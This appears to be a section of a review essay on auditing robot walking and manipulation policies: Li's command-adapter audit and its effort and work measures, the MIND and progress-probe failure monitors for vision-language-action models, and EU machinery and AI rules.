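An auditor can also test a policy through its inputs. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, Li (2026) tested publicly available walking policies this way on three simulated robots, the four-legged Go2 and ANYmal-D and the humanoid H1. Li calls this an audit, but its purpose is narrower than that of a safety audit. Li uses it to judge whether it is worth adding a learned module that adjusts the commands sent to a finished policy.

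Li replaced the policy's normal commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate with random ones, recorded what the robot did, and trained a network to predict the response over the next 0.32 seconds. On held-out Go2 walks, the network's predictions of displacement had an R² of 0.94. For the robot's lowest body height, R² was 0.88 when height was measured from the ground, but only 0.25 when it was measured in the simulator's fixed coordinates, where it also changes with the terrain. An auditor reading a logged "body height" would need to know which measure was used.

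The network also predicted an effort measure:

effort = average of |policy output × joint velocity|

This effort would be mechanical power if the policy's output were a torque, but a walking policy's output normally sets a joint target. Suppose a policy outputs zero, which commands the standing angle, while the knee is 0.2 radians beyond that angle and moving away from it at 2 radians per second. The effort is zero, but with the Mini Cheetah's gains, the motor would be applying 4.2 newton-metres against the motion and absorbing 8.4 watts.

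Li therefore calls the measure a proxy without a physical unit, and tested separately whether lowering it also lowered mechanical work, computed from the torques that the simulator applied:

work = sum of |torque × joint velocity| × time step

In this test, a program compared about 70 alternative commands at each decision. It looked for the one with the lowest predicted effort that kept the body high enough and preserved at least 90% of the predicted progress, then moved the command up to halfway towards it. These are the averages for the Go2 over 48 runs with each method:

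| | Normal commands | Adjusted commands | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort measure | 2.280 | 1.933 | −15.2% |
| Mechanical power | 71.88 W | 60.29 W | −16.1% |
| Time to finish | 1.905 s | 2.113 s | +10.9% |
| Mechanical work | 141.48 J | 129.89 J | −8.2% |

Lowering the effort measure also lowered mechanical work, but only by about half as much. Reading the 15.2% as an energy saving would be wrong mainly because it treats an average rate as a total, and the robot also walked for longer. It would also treat the policy output as a torque, but that added little error here because effort and power fell by similar amounts. None of these figures measures battery use. For ANYmal-D and H1, Li reports that the adjustments lowered effort by 3.9% and 4.7% but gives no torque-based figures, so the saving in work on those robots is unknown.

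A much simpler method saved at least as much energy. In a later comparison from identical starting positions, the Go2 used 135.1 joules with normal commands, 128.2 with the adjusted ones, and 126.9 when Li multiplied every command by 0.9.

### Replaying a moment with a different command

Li's audit tests whether a better command existed at a given moment and whether software could have picked it in advance. The simulator restarts the episode, repeats the recorded commands up to that moment, and then tries each alternative from exactly the same state. An accident investigator with a good simulator could use the same method to test whether the robot would have stayed up at a lower commanded speed.

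In a first test on the Go2, with three command scales, choosing the best scale in hindsight saved 5.2% of the work. A learned selector, choosing without knowing the outcome, saved only 0.55% more than picking the same scales at random in the same proportions. The response models were accurate on average, but the selector's typical error in estimating how much a command would change the work was 11.6%, more than twice the 5.2% saving. An auditor should expect the same difficulty with any prediction of a physical quantity, because predicting typical motion is much easier than ranking two similar alternatives.

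The main test added changes of heading and turning rate, with 960 replayed moments for each of four sets. Li required each set to gain at least 1% over both a fixed command and the random mixture, with at most 5% of choices failing the task or taking too long. No set met all the requirements. Two got a clear "no-go", and the results for the other two were too uncertain to decide. I think the option to abstain is one of the audit's strengths, because failing to find a gain in a small test is only weak evidence that none exists.

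### MIND's named features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes MIND, a monitor for vision-language-action models (VLAs) that uses hidden activity instead of outputs while a task is running. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity of one or more layers into features, which are named by a fixed rule from a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and the same must hold on new episodes.

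The monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how much of the time it has recently been active, and how often it switches on and off. A simple classifier, trained on successful and failed runs, combines these numbers into a failure score. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. In the basic version, the score is a weighted sum, so software can list the features that raised it most.

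The standard measure of such a monitor is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulation with π0.5, MIND scored 0.991, and a comparison monitor that used all the layers' activity without names scored 0.988. MIND caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, while the comparison monitor caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. MIND also raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. There were only 88 successful runs, so the difference in false alarms is two or three runs. The safest conclusion is that restricting the monitor to named features barely reduced its performance, if at all.

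Results on a physical arm were much weaker. MIND scored 0.70 and the unnamed monitor 0.74 on a task with a pot and a lid, and they scored 0.60 and 0.61 on a cup-stacking task. All four scores were too uncertain to rule out chance. The best version on the pot-and-lid task caught 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The team blames the recordings, which were short because the operator stopped a failing arm about two seconds after it went wrong.

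The MIND paper does not compare its monitor with one that uses only the arm's visible motion. It does test a rule that raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. In simulation, this rule raised the alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND. On the physical robot, the labels for MIND's concepts came from the arm's motion, the hand's joint sensors and the camera images, so a program that computed "lid grasped" directly from those sources might detect many of the same failures.

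### When a named explanation is wrong

Hidden features could still help an investigator find causes of failure that the motion doesn't reveal. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, a video doesn't show whether the policy had the bowl's position wrong or triggered the gripper too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy triggered the gripper too early. A language model then turns the record of active features into a short written diagnosis.

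Those diagnoses described the record well but often got the failure wrong. With the model OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about steps such as the grasp and the placing matched the record. The language model named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record. It was right in 3 of 8 cases on the physical pot-and-lid task and in 4 of 10 on the cups, where it called at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts normal.

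The team attributes the errors to a list of concepts too coarse to separate the types of failure. The naming rule may also contribute, because a feature can keep its name while firing in as few as 5% of the moments when the concept is true. When it doesn't fire, that is weak evidence that the policy "did not represent" a grasp.

When researchers steered OpenVLA by forcing a named motion feature on, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 concepts. In π0.5, forcing on the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The researchers attribute this reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, since ordinary probes trained on labels also pointed the wrong way. The feature still predicted the arm's next movement well, so an operator could use it as a forecast, but raising it to push the arm towards +x would have the opposite effect.

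### Progress as the named quantity

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, monitor a single quantity, the fraction of the task still to do. They ran successful demonstrations through π0.5 and fitted a linear probe to predict

fraction remaining = 1 − elapsed time / total time

from its hidden activity. While the robot works, the monitor subtracts the fraction that should remain at that moment in an average successful run. Suppose a task normally takes 200 steps. At step 100 half of it should remain, so if the probe reads 0.8, the score is 0.3 and the robot is behind schedule. Unlike MIND, this method needs no examples of failure.

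Bhardwaj and colleagues used 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, to compare it with monitors that rely on other information. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on three others.

| Monitor | What it uses | Trained on failures | AUROC | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Hidden activity | No | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-MLP | Hidden activity | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
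| FAIL-Detect (image version) | Camera images | No | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Camera images, through a separate large model | Yes | 0.922 | Not tested |
| FIPER (ACE) | Predicted actions | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| STAC | Predicted actions | No | 0.477 | 0.482 |

The two monitors that use predicted actions come closest to testing visible kinematics. Monitoring hidden activity worked better than either, although its lead over FIPER was small on new tasks. Neither action-based monitor uses the arm's measured motion, so the comparison doesn't show how well a monitor could do with joint positions and speeds alone.

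A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many failures. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the progress probe had detected 19% of failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. SAFE-MLP had detected 77% by the end but was slower on average.

Part of the probe's score depends only on elapsed time. The expected fraction falls as a run goes on, so the score rises in any run that lasts too long, even if the probe's reading never changes. If failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, a monitor that only counted steps would also separate them fairly well. Bhardwaj and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is hard to say how much the hidden activity adds. They did fit the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the image-and-language model that π0.5 builds on, which has had no training on robot actions. That probe scored 0.88, compared with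 0.93 for the π0.5 probe in the same test.

On a physical arm, the probe scored higher overall than every other monitor at judging both whole runs and individual moments, but its results varied widely between tasks. For individual moments, the AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far worse than guessing. An arm can spill beans while moving exactly on schedule, and the spill takes up only a small part of the image. Oddly, the AUROC for pouring was 0.84 when the probe had trained only on other tasks. With 20 runs per task, neither figure for pouring is very reliable.

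### Whether people do better with the readings

Unlike an alarm, an explanation is useful only if its reader understands it. MIND checked its diagnoses against the simulator and the record, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared alarms with failure times they had labelled by hand, and Li's audit ends in an automatic decision. None of them tested whether people could predict, debug or correct a robot better with the readings than without them. In Li, Peng and colleagues' experiment, drivers who stimulated hidden units controlled the car with less effort, but nobody tested whether they could explain what it was about to do.

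These experiments therefore do not show whether joint-level quantities help a person find a fault. To test this directly, researchers could plant known faults in a walking robot, such as a biased velocity estimate or a jammed knee. Two groups of engineers would then look for the cause, one with only videos and sensor logs, and the other with the controller's targets and estimates as well. The researchers should also record how confident the engineers are, because MIND's written diagnoses are fluent and specific even when wrong, and could make an investigator more confident but no more accurate.

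### What safety rules ask for

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), the European Union's main law on machine safety, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. A walking policy may not fit that description once its training has finished, and a policy that only moves the robot may not count as a safety component.

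The logging rule in the EU's AI Act, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. It defines the log by these purposes and doesn't specifically require a joint target or a velocity estimate. For machinery, however, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Under the political deal that preceded it, the European Commission can add such requirements through further legal acts, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

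Two technical standards were still in preparation in 2026. One, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers AI in systems that people's safety depends on. Voting on a draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed in April, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. A fixed program that blocks joint targets outside a permitted range would be one example.

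ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, including legged ones, in workplaces closed to the public. ISO listed it as a committee draft in mid-2026. According to its scope, such robots can become unstable without power. A monitor that detects a bad command on a fixed arm can often just stop the motors, but doing so on a humanoid could make it fall.
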